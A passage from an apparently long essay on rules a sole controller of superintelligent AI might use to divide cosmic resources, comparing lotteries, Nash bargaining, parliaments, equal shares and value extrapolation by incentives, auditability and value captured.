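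These arguments work best when there are many draws. In a large legislature chosen by Amar's method, a party with a tenth of the votes in every district would win about a tenth of the seats, and after a bad result it could hope to do better at the next election. Separate draws for each region of space would work similarly, but a one-winner draw for the universe would be like filling a one-seat legislature with no further elections, so a minority that lost would have no later chance to win.

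The losers could accept that the draw was fair and still object to the result. One person would own 20 billion galaxies, and billions of others would depend on her goodwill. An equal chance of winning doesn't explain why anyone had to lose so much when the controller could have given everyone a share.

Walden's *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* considers a rescuer who must choose between a larger and a smaller group. Some philosophers say fairness requires something like a coin toss, so that the smaller group has a chance. Walden replies that chance may already have put people in one group or the other, and that if a coin toss is fair, this earlier arrangement can count as a lottery too. A controller would be wrong to extend this argument to its own rise to power, because its competitors did not have equal odds, and a company or government that spends years trying to get ahead hasn't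 won by chance.

Finally, the winner may want to destroy things. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would destroy a great deal of value if they could, for example by triggering a collapse of the vacuum that would wipe out the universe. In a draw with one winner, the chance of picking one of these people equals the share of tickets they hold. The chance rises with the number of winners, and if the rate is one in 10,000, a group of 10,000 winners would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Forethought doubts, however, that one person could do such damage alone.

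The controller could remove the worst options before the draw, as it could in a parliament. Voters would still have reason to vote honestly, since each would do best by naming her favourite among the options left. It would be hard to hold the winner to those options for billions of years. The watchmen that Forethought proposes putting on every probe could stop a winner from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, but only if they worked every time. Forethought says such reliability isn't achievable today.

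## Conduct before the rule is applied, and the controller's discretion

Headcounts and lotteries both divide resources among people as they are when the controller applies the rule. But people who can guess the rule in advance will act on their guess, and their actions could matter more than the division itself. If they expect galaxies to go to whoever owns the most AI, they will try to own more of it while its builders are deciding how careful to be.

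A rule can affect what people do beforehand only through their expectations. A well-designed rule that nobody expects won't improve their earlier conduct, and a false rumour about the rule can do harm. Timing also affects what people will promise. Before anyone has superintelligence, a country with a one-in-five chance of winning the race might prefer a guaranteed fifth of all resources to racing for everything, and its rival might likewise prefer a guaranteed four fifths, so the two could agree to share. Once one of them has won, the winner no longer has that reason to agree.

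### Four divisions and what they encourage

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has compared four ways to divide resources with these incentives in mind.

One rule divides resources in proportion to what people already control, especially AI systems. A variant divides them by how much power each party could use in a conflict. Hubinger rejects both, arguing that the result would be a moral catastrophe if the owners did nothing good with their share, and that expecting such a division encourages people to gain control of AI instead of making it safe.

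The second effect can be strong. Suppose Tara expects to get 10 units if the arrival of advanced AI goes well, which has an 80 percent chance. She could spend a year on safety work that raises the chance to 81 percent and her average from 8 units to 8.1. Or she could spend the year buying shares in AI companies. If the shares add more than an eighth of a unit to what she gets when the arrival goes well, she gains more by buying them, although the safety work would also have helped the other nine people.

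It is unclear whether today's shareholdings would affect the division of resources. *On Owning Galaxies* mocks the idea of shareholders as galactic landlords and argues that no existing structures will survive. A commenter agreed that property rights might not survive but thought the possibility that they would was worth considering. People who expect them to survive will act on that belief whether or not they are right. The LessWrong critic who wants inalienable shares thinks some already do, citing popular jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass." He worries that such people will fight any safety measure that delays their payout.

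The AI Futures Project would reserve some resources for altruists partly because of a similar worry, that people who expect bargaining power to settle the division will jockey for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Yet under the treaty in its *AI 2040*, nations vote on which training practices are unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. A critic of the treaty objects that agreements are supposed to limit the use of force, and that this one only makes its use better informed.

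Hubinger also rejects equal shares for everyone now alive. He thinks this division would make living people oligarchs over everyone born later and could lock in present values. Equal shares also encourage people to spread their ideals as widely as possible and to create more people who hold them.

A commenter defended equal shares and saw nothing wrong with living people using resources for their own goals. On this view, utilitarians who want more for future people can use their own shares, and if they take from everyone else's, they invite the same treatment in return. The commenter also thought that superintelligence would arrive too soon for a population race to matter much, and that people could agree not to have one. This is right about having more children, but beliefs and digital copies of a person can spread much faster.

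One objection to giving everything to people born early is that you would not choose this if you didn't know whether you would be born early or late. A defender of that division refused to reason from that position because later people may differ from us in systematic ways, for instance by having modified themselves. The defender added that if there is a sound argument for giving later people more, a superintelligent AI working for a living person should find it and act on it. This offers future people some reassurance, but only if the living person's values allow such an argument to succeed.

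Hubinger comes closest to endorsing a third division, in which an aligned AI puts resources wherever they do the most good and gives existing people no special weight. He thinks this creates neither good nor bad incentives, and that living people might not agree to it. Another commenter thought the incentives could be terrible, because anyone who suspects that his atoms would do more good in another use has a strong reason to stop the plan.

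The last option is to reward people in proportion to the social value they created, as an AI assesses it in retrospect. Hubinger thinks this gives people the best incentives now. Its weakness is that those who did the most good before the division may not do much good with galaxies afterwards. Of the four options, he would prefer some mixture of this and the AI's own judgment, but he thinks the real answer is to ask an aligned superintelligence. A sole controller would still have to tell an AI with no aims of its own whose idea of a good answer to use.

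### Rewarding the person who saves the world

The main objection to rewarding past contribution is that nobody is left to penalize someone who gambles with the world and loses. Suppose Tara has a plan with a 10 percent chance of saving the world, and Rui has one with 15 percent. Only one plan can go ahead, and if it fails, everyone dies. Everyone is safer if Tara stands aside, but whether she wants to depends on the reward. The table shows how many units she gets on average if the other nine people share equally whatever the rescuer doesn't receive.

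| Units for the rescuer | Tara uses her own plan | Tara stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the same as everyone | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.83 |

She does better with the worse plan once the rescuer's share exceeds about 14 units. The homebodies would hardly be tempted, since they don't want more space. The reward therefore attracts people with linear views. The commenter who raised this problem adds that it appeals most to people who are selfish and reckless and who want things most people don't.

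The middle row shows what would happen if *AI 2040*'s reserve of 10 percent for people who behaved altruistically went to one person, and everyone then shared the rest equally. The temptation would be much greater among 8 billion people, where the winner would have almost 900 million times as much as anyone else. If thousands of people split the reserve, and Tara expected to be one of them no matter who saved the world, she would have no reason to gamble. The same commenter suggests something similar, a fairly low cap, so that the person who saved the world gets about as much as anyone in the top percentile of helpfulness. The drawback is that the rule offers little extra to someone who has to make an enormous sacrifice.

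The AI could also judge people by what they had reason to expect at the time. Tara would then get no credit for a plan that worked, because she should have known that Rui's was better. But the AI would have to decide which arguments she should have found convincing and avoid rewarding overconfidence.

Another suggestion is to start everyone with a full share and reduce it according to the danger they caused. Someone whose actions destroyed the world in two thirds of possible timelines would keep a third. A critic replied that a plan with an 80 percent chance of killing everyone usually doesn't do so in 80 percent of timelines, because the design is either flawed and fails in nearly all of them or sound and works in nearly all of them. If Tara's gamble pays off, an AI looking back would therefore conclude that she had endangered almost nobody.

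The LessWrong critic objects that any reward for altruism is unusually easy to game, because people will aim at whatever the judges measure. He also expects people who fear permanent poverty to accumulate wealth instead of doing good in hope of a reward. Some gaming would be harmless, since a malaria net works just as well when the donor gave it to earn a reward. Deciding what counts as altruism is harder. Missionaries, vegan activists and AI safety researchers all think they are helping others, and a controller that ranks their contributions has already chosen between their value systems.

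### If the AI could read people's values

Many of the tricks in earlier sections work because the AI has to ask people what they want. If it could instead work this out from their brains or behaviour, Tara could no longer claim that anything less than 60 units is useless to her, and the AI wouldn't have to withhold half of the universe to keep her honest. But she could still change the facts the AI reads.

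Suppose she persuades one of the eight homebodies to support her project before the AI looks. The last column shows how many units the project gets before and after.

| Rule | Lies that would fail | Changes that would still pay | Tara's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | None, since the AI doesn't ask about values | Copies, converts | 10 → 20 |
| Equal shares per value system | Passing off one view as two | A real split | 33.3 → 33.3 |
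| Satiable views first, then equal shares for linear views | Posing as easy to satisfy | Really coming to want a fixed amount | 49.5 → 49.5 |
| Nash bargaining, one party per person | Posing as hard to please | Copies, converts, becoming harder to please | 49.5 → 66 |
| Parliament with proportional chances and a Nash deal | Misstating a view to its delegate | Copies, converts | 49.5 → 66 |
| Random dictatorship | None, since honesty already pays | Copies, converts | 10 → 20 on average |

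If the controller weights views by its own credence in them, winning converts doesn't increase a view's share either, so everyone lobbies the controller instead. Threats also still work in a Nash bargain that reproduces the real distribution of power. An AI that can read minds would recognise a bluff, so Tara would have to mean her threat.

People might also change their own tastes. If someone with square-root utility in a Nash bargain really comes to value space linearly, he gains as many units as he would have by lying. He is 22 percent better off even when measured by his original utility function.

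A party can gain more by persuading a rival to want less than by winning a convert. If Tara persuades Rui to be fully content with one distant unit, she gets 98 units under both the Nash solution and the rule that serves satiable views first. Equal shares per person don't have this weakness, because Rui keeps his ten units no matter what he wants. The problem could be worse with digital minds because, as Forethought points out, people could design them never to complain and to enjoy their servitude. An AI that read such a mind would correctly find it content, so a rule that gives each party only what it needs would give the mind almost nothing.

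It is hard to say which of these changes count as manipulation. A homebody who joins Tara after a fair argument may have learned something. Other converts join under pressure, as in Forethought's examples of conquest, and later come to believe what they profess. The AI would find both kinds of convert sincere. Values can also spread without any plan to influence the division. For example, people who care about the far future may save more and have more children.

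The controller could use the values people had before they had any reason to change them. But then the AI would have to reconstruct those values from old records, and the rule would hold people to opinions they had since abandoned for good reasons.

Some people may also have no preferences for the AI to read. According to Forethought, many people have no view on the questions that would determine how good the future is. A homebody, for example, may never have wondered how much a second galaxy would be worth to her. The AI would have to work out what such people would want if they thought about it.

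### The choices inside idealised reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed the best-known method in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI predicts what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It then acts where these wishes agree. The process starts by weighting all humans equally, although their extrapolated wishes could include a different weighting.

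One supporter doubts that the starting list matters much. He predicts that extrapolating from his brain alone would give the same final answer as extrapolating from everybody's, because he would want other people's values to count and his selfish desires need few resources. If the same were true of the controller, the controller could have the AI extrapolate the controller's own values and would not need an allocation rule.

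Forethought gives reasons to doubt this. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so present agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after much more of it. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People might also diverge because they take advice from AIs with different training and personalities.

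The reflection procedure must specify what to do when a person's wishes conflict, how much weight to give her first intuitions relative to a theory's simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far she may move from her present views. Forethought argues that someone who denies that morality is objective has little reason to think there is one correct way to reflect. If there is an objective moral truth, different procedures are more likely to converge on it, but people might not want to act on it.

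These settings can affect the division more than the choice of rule does. Suppose the controller uses Nash bargaining with one party per person, and applies it to what the ten people would want after reflection. If the eight homebodies still want only their home, Tara gets 49.5 units. If they all come to share Tara's project, her project gets 90 units and Rui's gets 10. If each of them ends up with a separate linear project, Tara gets 10.

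A controller could exploit this without lying. Forethought expects that each person will be able to run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point. A controller that ran them all could keep the version of each claimant that it liked best. The controller could avoid this by fixing the procedure before seeing any results. Averaging over many procedures would also help, but someone would still have to choose which ones to include.

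Or each person could choose how to reflect. This takes the choice away from the controller, but it creates another way to game the rule. Some people would want a process that doesn't let them question their starting beliefs. If weight depends on the number of adherents, a creed that forbids doubt would keep all its members, while open-minded groups would lose some of theirs.

Others would refuse to let their reflective selves decide anything. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. Most people would buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money differently, perhaps because they could no longer justify putting their partner first.

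Equal shares per person largely avoid the problem. The AI can hand out space without knowing anyone's considered values, and owners can reflect as much or as little as they like. Some questions of interpretation remain if the rule limits what owners may do. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even an advanced AI might have to reflect at length to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

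### What outsiders could check

An audit can't force a sole controller to do anything, but it could help one that wants people to believe it will follow its rule, especially if it commits to the rule before its control is complete. In an online debate about whose values a powerful AI should serve, one participant said the AI's instructions were the natural thing to audit and thought this favoured simple principles, such as equal weight for every living person. Another thought equal weight was hardly worth discussing, because a handful of powerful people would negotiate an ad hoc division instead. A sole controller may not have to negotiate with anyone, in which case it could choose equal weight on its own.

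Equal shares would be the easiest rule to audit. People could look for their own names on a published register, and neighbours could spot invented ones. Everyone could also see when the controller closed the list and whether it excluded digital minds, so even people who objected to those choices would know what they were. Digital minds would be much harder to count. Forethought notes that, from space, a computer running uploaded people would probably look much like one running hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

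Outsiders could also read a list of value systems and survey the adherents of each, but they couldn't check the controller's credences. If the controller published weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent but believed 60, 30 and 10, nobody could show it.

A controller that added up utilities could cheat by choosing their scale. Scale makes no difference in a Nash bargain, but the shape of the utility curve matters under both methods. If the AI models Tara's utility as her space raised to the power of 0.9, when it is actually linear, she gets 46.9 units instead of 49.5. An error of that size would be very hard to detect, and across 20 billion galaxies she would lose about half a billion of them. The disagreement point is easy to inspect if the controller assigns everyone zero, but not if it claims to be copying a real bargain.

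A parliament could publish its debates. Tara could then see whether her delegate had argued her case, and she could rerun the debate if the controller released the models. But nobody could do this for animals or people not yet born. Even an accurate transcript wouldn't show which options the controller had kept off the agenda.

The random draw is easier to secure. Each of the ten people could seal a number from 0 to 9 in an envelope. Once all the envelopes were sealed, they would open them, add the numbers and use the last digit of the total to pick the winner. If even one person had chosen at random and kept the number secret, everyone would have an equal chance. Outsiders could confirm the result, provided the controller couldn't read the envelopes first or hold a second draw.

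Idealised values would be the hardest input to check. If the AI announced that Tara would give up her project after a million years of thought, her protests wouldn't show it was wrong, since her present self could disagree with a correct result. Even a sound explanation might not convince her. Forethought compares this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters. The controller could publish the procedure beforehand and let outsiders confirm that it ran only once, which would rule out picking among results. Outsiders would still have to trust that the result was what Tara would have concluded.

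## How much of the attainable value each rule captures

Even if outsiders confirmed that a controller had followed its rule exactly, most of the universe could still have gone to waste. How much is wasted depends on which view of value is correct. The table shows the results for the ten people, with scores averaged where chance plays a part.

| Rule | Homebodies | Tara | Rui | Unused units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
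| Equal shares per person, no trade | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 79.2 |
| Equal shares per person, with trade | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Equal shares per value system, no trade | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33 |
| Shares by credence (50, 40, 10), no trade | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 49.5 |
| Satiable views first | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Partial Allocation | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 49.5 |
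| Parliament, majority rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Parliament, proportional chances, with a deal | 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Parliament, proportional chances, no deal | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 79.2 |
| Lottery with one winner | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 79.2 |
| Lottery with further draws for unused units | 0.80 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0 |

If the homebodies' view is correct, their column gives the fraction of the attainable value that each rule captures, and most rules do well. Majority rule is as good as Nash bargaining, because leaving 99 units empty loses no value on this view. Equal shares per value system do worst but still capture a third.

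Now suppose that Tara's view is correct. Majority rule captures nothing. Equal shares per value system capture more than three times as much as equal shares per person. The best rules that treat Tara and Rui alike capture just under half of the attainable value, because they give Rui as much as Tara. A controller could do better only by favouring Tara. For example, the Nash bargain with weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent gives her 0.792.

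Four rules each score 1, 0.495 and 0.495. They are the best in the table if the homebodies are right, and within about 0.001 of the best if Tara is right.

A controller that doesn't know who is right could weight each column by its credence in that view. With credences of 50, 40 and 10 percent, those four rules capture 0.75 of the attainable value on average, compared with 0.50 for majority rule and 0.45 for equal shares per person without trade. The credence-weighted Nash bargain reaches 0.84. The maximum is 0.90, reached by giving the homebodies their home, Tara everything else and Rui nothing. But these averages assume that a perfect score matters equally on every view, which Lloyd rejects.

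### Rare views among billions of people

Two of the ten people want distant space. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a world where such people are rare. It divides the people who hold power after an explosion in AI capabilities into three types. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist ideal of a person devoted to helping all beings, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing societies. Rivals also have linear preferences, but they want something incompatible, such as untouched space or copies of themselves. Easygoers have preferences with diminishing returns and care little about distant galaxies. If Tara is right, she is a bodhisattva, Rui is a rival and the homebodies are easygoers.

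In the model, people buy space at auction. Easygoers bid up prices in and around the Milky Way, and space farther out stays cheap. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, equally rich on average, the bodhisattvas get *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the distant space. Their view is correct by assumption, so the future achieves the same fraction of the attainable value.

Suppose each of *N* powerholders is a bodhisattva with probability *p* and a rival with probability *q*. If there is at least one person of either type, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If there is nobody of either type, which has a probability of (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*, distant space does no good. The expected value is therefore

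*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*).

One of Forethought's examples sets both rates at 1 in 10,000, which gives these results:

| Powerholders | Expected fraction of attainable value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.50 |

At first, each person added to the group is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once the group almost certainly contains some, adding people only brings their actual share closer to the expected one.

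Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. It guesses that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to use most of their resources to do the most good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Because this range is so wide, if rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders helps by a similar amount until the gains stop at between 100,000 and a million people. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the gains stop earlier, at about 1/*q* people.

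Forethought doesn't apply the model to particular allocation rules, so this calculation extends it. It assumes 8 billion claimants and sets both rates at 1 in 10,000. Equal shares without exchange give the bodhisattvas one ten-thousandth of all space, so the future achieves one ten-thousandth of the attainable value. A lottery with one winner has the same expected value but achieves nothing 9,999 times out of 10,000. A Nash bargain gives the easygoers the Milky Way and splits the rest evenly between 800,000 bodhisattvas and 800,000 rivals, so it captures about half of the attainable value, or 5,000 times as much as equal shares.

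Other rules that move unwanted space to people who want it do about as well, including free trade in equal shares, serving satiable views first, and holding another lottery for whatever the winner leaves. Giving each value system an equal share could capture a third of the attainable value or a thousandth, depending on how many rival views the AI lists.

The easygoers would hardly notice the difference, because they hold 99.98 percent of the Milky Way under equal shares and all of it after a bargain. A controller that surveyed people's satisfaction would get almost the same results for a rule that captures half of the attainable value as for one that captures a ten-thousandth.

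The controller also wouldn't need to include everyone. At these rates, 100,000 people drawn at random who shared everything and traded freely would capture as much value on average as all 8 billion, though the people left out could still object that this was unfair. Forethought finds that the best number of people to include falls to about 10,000 if a single malicious person could destroy everything, but this risk matters less if the controller's AI can stop such a person.

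### How common are rivals?

The factor of 5,000 depends on rivals being as rare as bodhisattvas. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rougher and much less favourable guess. They suggest that if 1 in *N* people are altruists of the right kind, those altruists might make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences. If *N* is 10,000, the altruists are 1 in 1,000 of that group, which implies that a tenth of all people want as much space as they can get.

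The table keeps bodhisattvas at 1 in 10,000 and varies the number of rivals.

| Rivals | Captured by a Nash bargain | Compared with equal shares without exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 | 5,000 times as much |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 900 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 10 times |

In general, moving unwanted space to people who want it multiplies the captured value by 1/(*p* + *q*), so the gain is larger when fewer people want distant space.

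Moorhouse and MacAskill see reasons to expect few rivals and reasons to expect many. Few people today have cosmic ambitions, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But reflection and great wealth could make linear views much more common. In that case, Nash bargaining still does better than equal shares, but it captures only a tiny fraction of the attainable value unless the rivals also have something in common.

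### Goods that everyone values a little

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, though none wants it enough to provide it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself or with "consensium," meaning anything everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as consensium and puts almost no value on other people's simulations.

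Let *x*ᵢ be the amount of space that person *i*'s private project gets, *y* the total amount that goes to the common good, and *m* the weight each person puts on that good. Then

*u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *m* × *y*.

If one person moves a galaxy from her own project to the common good, she loses 1 and gains only *m*, so she won't do it. If all *N* people do it together, each loses 1 and gains *N* × *m*. Pooling therefore leaves each person at least as well off when *N* is at least 1/*m*. With a million people and *m* = 1/1,000, each person gets 1 from using her galaxy separately and 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000 from pooling.

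Hybrid goods can't produce gains this large between two people. If both have linear preferences, even a perfect hybrid only doubles what each would get from half the space. A hundredfold gain would need a hybrid nearly ideal for 100 value systems.

Some rules reach the pooled outcome and others don't:

- **Nash bargaining** reaches it. Pooling produces the largest possible total and gives everyone an equal part of it, so it also produces the largest product.
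- **A parliament** reaches it if delegates can make binding deals. Even majority rule works here, because 500,001 people who took all the space for their private projects would get only about 2 each.
- **Equal shares without coordination** leave everyone at 1, with no consensium at all.
- **A self-interested lottery winner** spends all million galaxies on herself. Owning more space doesn't change the fact that she values her own simulations a thousand times as much.

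Delegates under proportional chances need binding deals because each can gain by breaking them. A delegate who breaks a deal to vote for her own project gains a one-in-a-million chance of a million galaxies, worth 1 on average. She gives up a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth 1,000, which is worth only 0.001 on average.

Trade fixed the problem with equal shares in the ten-person example, but it might not do so here. Someone who keeps her galaxy while everyone else pools theirs gets almost 1,001 instead of 1,000. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses, perhaps because the AI misjudged what she wanted. If only 90 percent need to sign, each person hopes to be among the other 10 percent. People might also alter themselves to stop caring about the common good so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought is sceptical that voluntary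 contracts can solve these problems and thinks a government with the power to tax is the most promising way to fund such goods. A sole controller could do something similar by setting aside a common fund when handing out equal shares.

The gains from pooling depend on people spending more on the common good when it becomes cheaper. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, regardless of how much each dollar achieves. If they kept doing this, pooling wouldn't increase their contributions.

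For some preferences, a single owner would even leave more for the common good than a group would. Suppose ten people share 100 units, and each wants exactly one unit for herself and values a unit of the common good at 0.05. If they all gave up the unit they want for themselves, each would gain 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and lose 1, so they keep ten units and leave 90 for the common good. A single owner would keep one unit and leave 99. This case is relevant to Herd's hopes for a benevolent ruler, but it requires the ruler's selfish wants to be modest.

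What people agree on also matters. They might pool their galaxies to punish wrongdoers, or to keep space empty as a nature reserve. They might also prefer a less universal good. A nationalist who values national benefit 100 times as much as consensium would rather pool with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people on Earth.

If the shared good is the right one, though, pooling could matter more than any other part of a rule. Suppose a tenth of people are rivals, but they and everyone else put at least a little weight on what the bodhisattvas want. A bargain that moved only unwanted space would capture 0.001 of the attainable value, while one that pooled everything would capture nearly all of it, as long as *N* × *m* was above 1. Forethought estimates that *m* is probably between 1 in a million and 1, so even a fairly weak shared interest could be enough among billions of people.

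### Bounded and unbounded views

The cases so far assume that the correct view is either fully satiable or linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish more cases and ask when trade and compromise would lead to a mostly great future, meaning one that achieves most of the attainable value. A view is bounded above if it sets a limit on how good things can get. Views also differ in whether bads weigh much more heavily than goods, and in whether goods and bads are added into a single total or totaled separately.

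| Correct view | Mostly great future if people carry out some threats? | If nobody does? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, one total, bads not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, one total, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above, separate totals | Unlikely | Likely |
| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views can share its resources | Unlikely without such sharing |
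| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

If goods and bads are totalled separately, a large enough future may reach both the ceiling on goods and the floor on bads. If the floor is as deep as the ceiling is high, the two cancel and the future is worth nothing. If the floor is deeper, or if there is no floor, the future is probably worse than nothing.

A sole controller could prevent many threats, which would move it toward the right-hand column. The allocation rule would then matter mainly for unbounded views. But owners can do terrible things without threatening anyone. On a view that counts bads separately, the harm done by a few cruel owners could outweigh the good done by everyone else, so limits on what owners may do might matter more than how resources are divided.

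MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade brought his estimate close to 10 percent, and after further study he settled on 5 to 10 percent. That estimate covers many possible futures, not only those with a sole controller.

The correct view might also be neither satiable nor linear. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a "saturation view," on which each additional copy or near-copy of a life adds less value than the last. He compares the possible kinds of life to a dark colour wheel. Creating one kind lights up one spot, and the best future lights up the whole wheel. He doesn't claim that the view is correct, but he thinks it is the best option for people who reject total utilitarianism.

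If this view is roughly right, splitting distant space between Tara and Rui could be better than giving all of it to either of them. Equal shares among billions of people with different projects would also capture more value than the linear model predicts. Any space the easygoers left empty would still go to waste. Disturbingly, the view also implies that further copies of a life of extreme suffering matter less and less, which MacAskill considers its least appealing feature.

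### If a few uses contain most of the value

In the bodhisattva model, space that serves any other project is worthless, and some people think this is close to the truth. The 86 billion neurons in one human brain could instead make about 430 rat brains, and one of these uses may be far more valuable than the other. Technology will add many more options, and some arrangement that hardly anyone finds appealing may produce vastly more value than anything people want to build. In one online version of this argument, humanity might capture as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the attainable value.

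A simple formula shows what this means for a rule. Let *f* be the fraction of space that goes to the best use, and let *e* be the average value of the remaining space, compared with the same amount of space in its best use. The future then achieves

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*.

| Average value of other space (*e*) | *f* = 0.0001, as under equal shares | *f* = 0.5, as under a Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|
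| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

The choice of rule barely matters if ordinary uses of space are half as good as the best one, but it matters a great deal if they are nearly worthless. Some rules may still work when value is that concentrated, so a controller should look for one that gets more space to the people who want the best use.

MacAskill leans toward the lower rows. In the same interview, he suggests that two utilitarians with different ideas of happiness might each consider the other's preferred kind of happiness worthless, or a tenth as valuable as their own.

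The most common reply to the pessimists is that a use of resources can be rare among the possible uses and still be common in practice. Almost no way of shaping metal produces an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people want to fly. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* finds inadequate the related argument that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless because the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. Dividing resources is one way to get a future between those extremes, since devoting a tenth of all space to the best use achieves at least a tenth of the attainable value.

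The reply fails if nobody wants the best use, because *f* is then 0 and every rule that counts only the claimants' own values captures just *e*. Some good might still arise as a by-product, because people with almost any goal will gather knowledge and build complex things. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. In their analogy, someone who wants to be well read will end up with many books, but far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible. A controller worried about this could give some weight to views that nobody holds, through its own credences or through extra seats in a parliament. It could also ask what people would want after long reflection.

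### Worst cases for fair rules

The results so far depend on particular mixes of people. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, look for guarantees that hold for any mix. As in the earlier case of gardens and temples, people care only about how much goes to projects they approve of. Spending everything on the most popular project maximizes total utility. A fair rule must instead give each of *n* people a utility of at least 1/*n*.

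Fairness can reduce total utility. Suppose ten people approve only of gardens, and 100 others each approve only of a different project of their own. Spending everything on gardens produces the maximum total utility, 10. Fairness requires giving 1/110 of the budget to each of the 100 private projects, which leaves 10/110 for gardens. The first ten people then have a total utility of 10 × 10/110 = 0.91, and the other 100 have 100 × 1/110 = 0.91. The total is 1.82, or 18 percent of the maximum.

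Michorzewski and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that with *K* projects, no fair rule can guarantee more than 2/√*K* of the highest total. They also simulated 1,000 people choosing among 10 or 50 projects, with preferences drawn from three models.

| Rule | Guarantee in the worst case | With a million projects | Average in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's share goes to the most popular project she approves of | about 2/√*K* | 0.002 | 92–99% |
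| Nash product | about 2/√*K* | 0.002 | 85–97% |
| Each person spreads her share over all the projects she approves of | at most about 3/*K*^(2/3) | 0.0003 | 73–97% |
| Help the worst-off person as much as possible | 1/*K* | 0.000001 | 72–97% |

The Nash product protects groups as well as individuals, but this doesn't lower the share of attainable value it guarantees by much. Equal shares do worse if people spend them without considering each other's preferences. If each person instead puts her share into the most popular project she approves of, equal shares match the Nash product in the worst case and beat it in the simulations. A controller that wanted to keep equal shares could therefore capture a good deal more value just by telling people which projects others liked.

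The simulations are probably too optimistic for dividing the universe. The simulated people approved of about half of the projects on average, so it was easy to find projects that many of them liked. The worst cases involve people who each approve of a single project, as Tara and Rui do. On the other hand, the setting has no satiable views, so it leaves out the way to please most people that uses the fewest resources.

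These guarantees also measure satisfaction, and the correct view might be unpopular. If Tara is right and the gardeners are wrong, spending everything on gardens produces the most satisfaction and none of the value. A fair rule could then give up 82 percent of the highest total satisfaction without losing any value, because it would give Tara's project something, while maximizing satisfaction would give everything to the gardens.

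### If people influence each other's values

The bodhisattva model treats each person's values as independent of everyone else's, so it leaves out a benefit that Forethought thinks could come from people arguing with each other. Ten to a hundred people of equal power can challenge each other's views, while a lone ruler's flatterers would not challenge the ruler's. A larger group may also include advocates of rare views who work out the best version of a neglected idea and persuade others to adopt it. Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 people, because by then the group probably includes someone who tells an AI to develop the strongest version of every known value system and to invent millions of new ones.

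If debate of this kind works, people with a rare view can gain far more by persuading others than from their own share of space. This favours rules, such as releasing space in stages, that give people time to talk before they make permanent choices. A small share would also be worth more than the formulas suggest, because Tara could use hers to show other people what she has in mind.

But influence can also make people too similar. For its numbers, Forethought assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living people do. It admits that a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so another member would be less likely to add a new view. A controller that shares with everyone avoids this at first, but the problem could return if everyone then took moral advice from the same AI.

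Suppose all 8 billion people ended up with the values of one person chosen at random. If 1 in 10,000 people had been bodhisattvas, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone had the right values, and otherwise nobody would. A Nash bargain would then do no better on average than a lottery with one winner, because people would have no differences in values left to trade on. If the AI led everyone to the correct view instead, nearly any rule would capture almost all of the attainable value.
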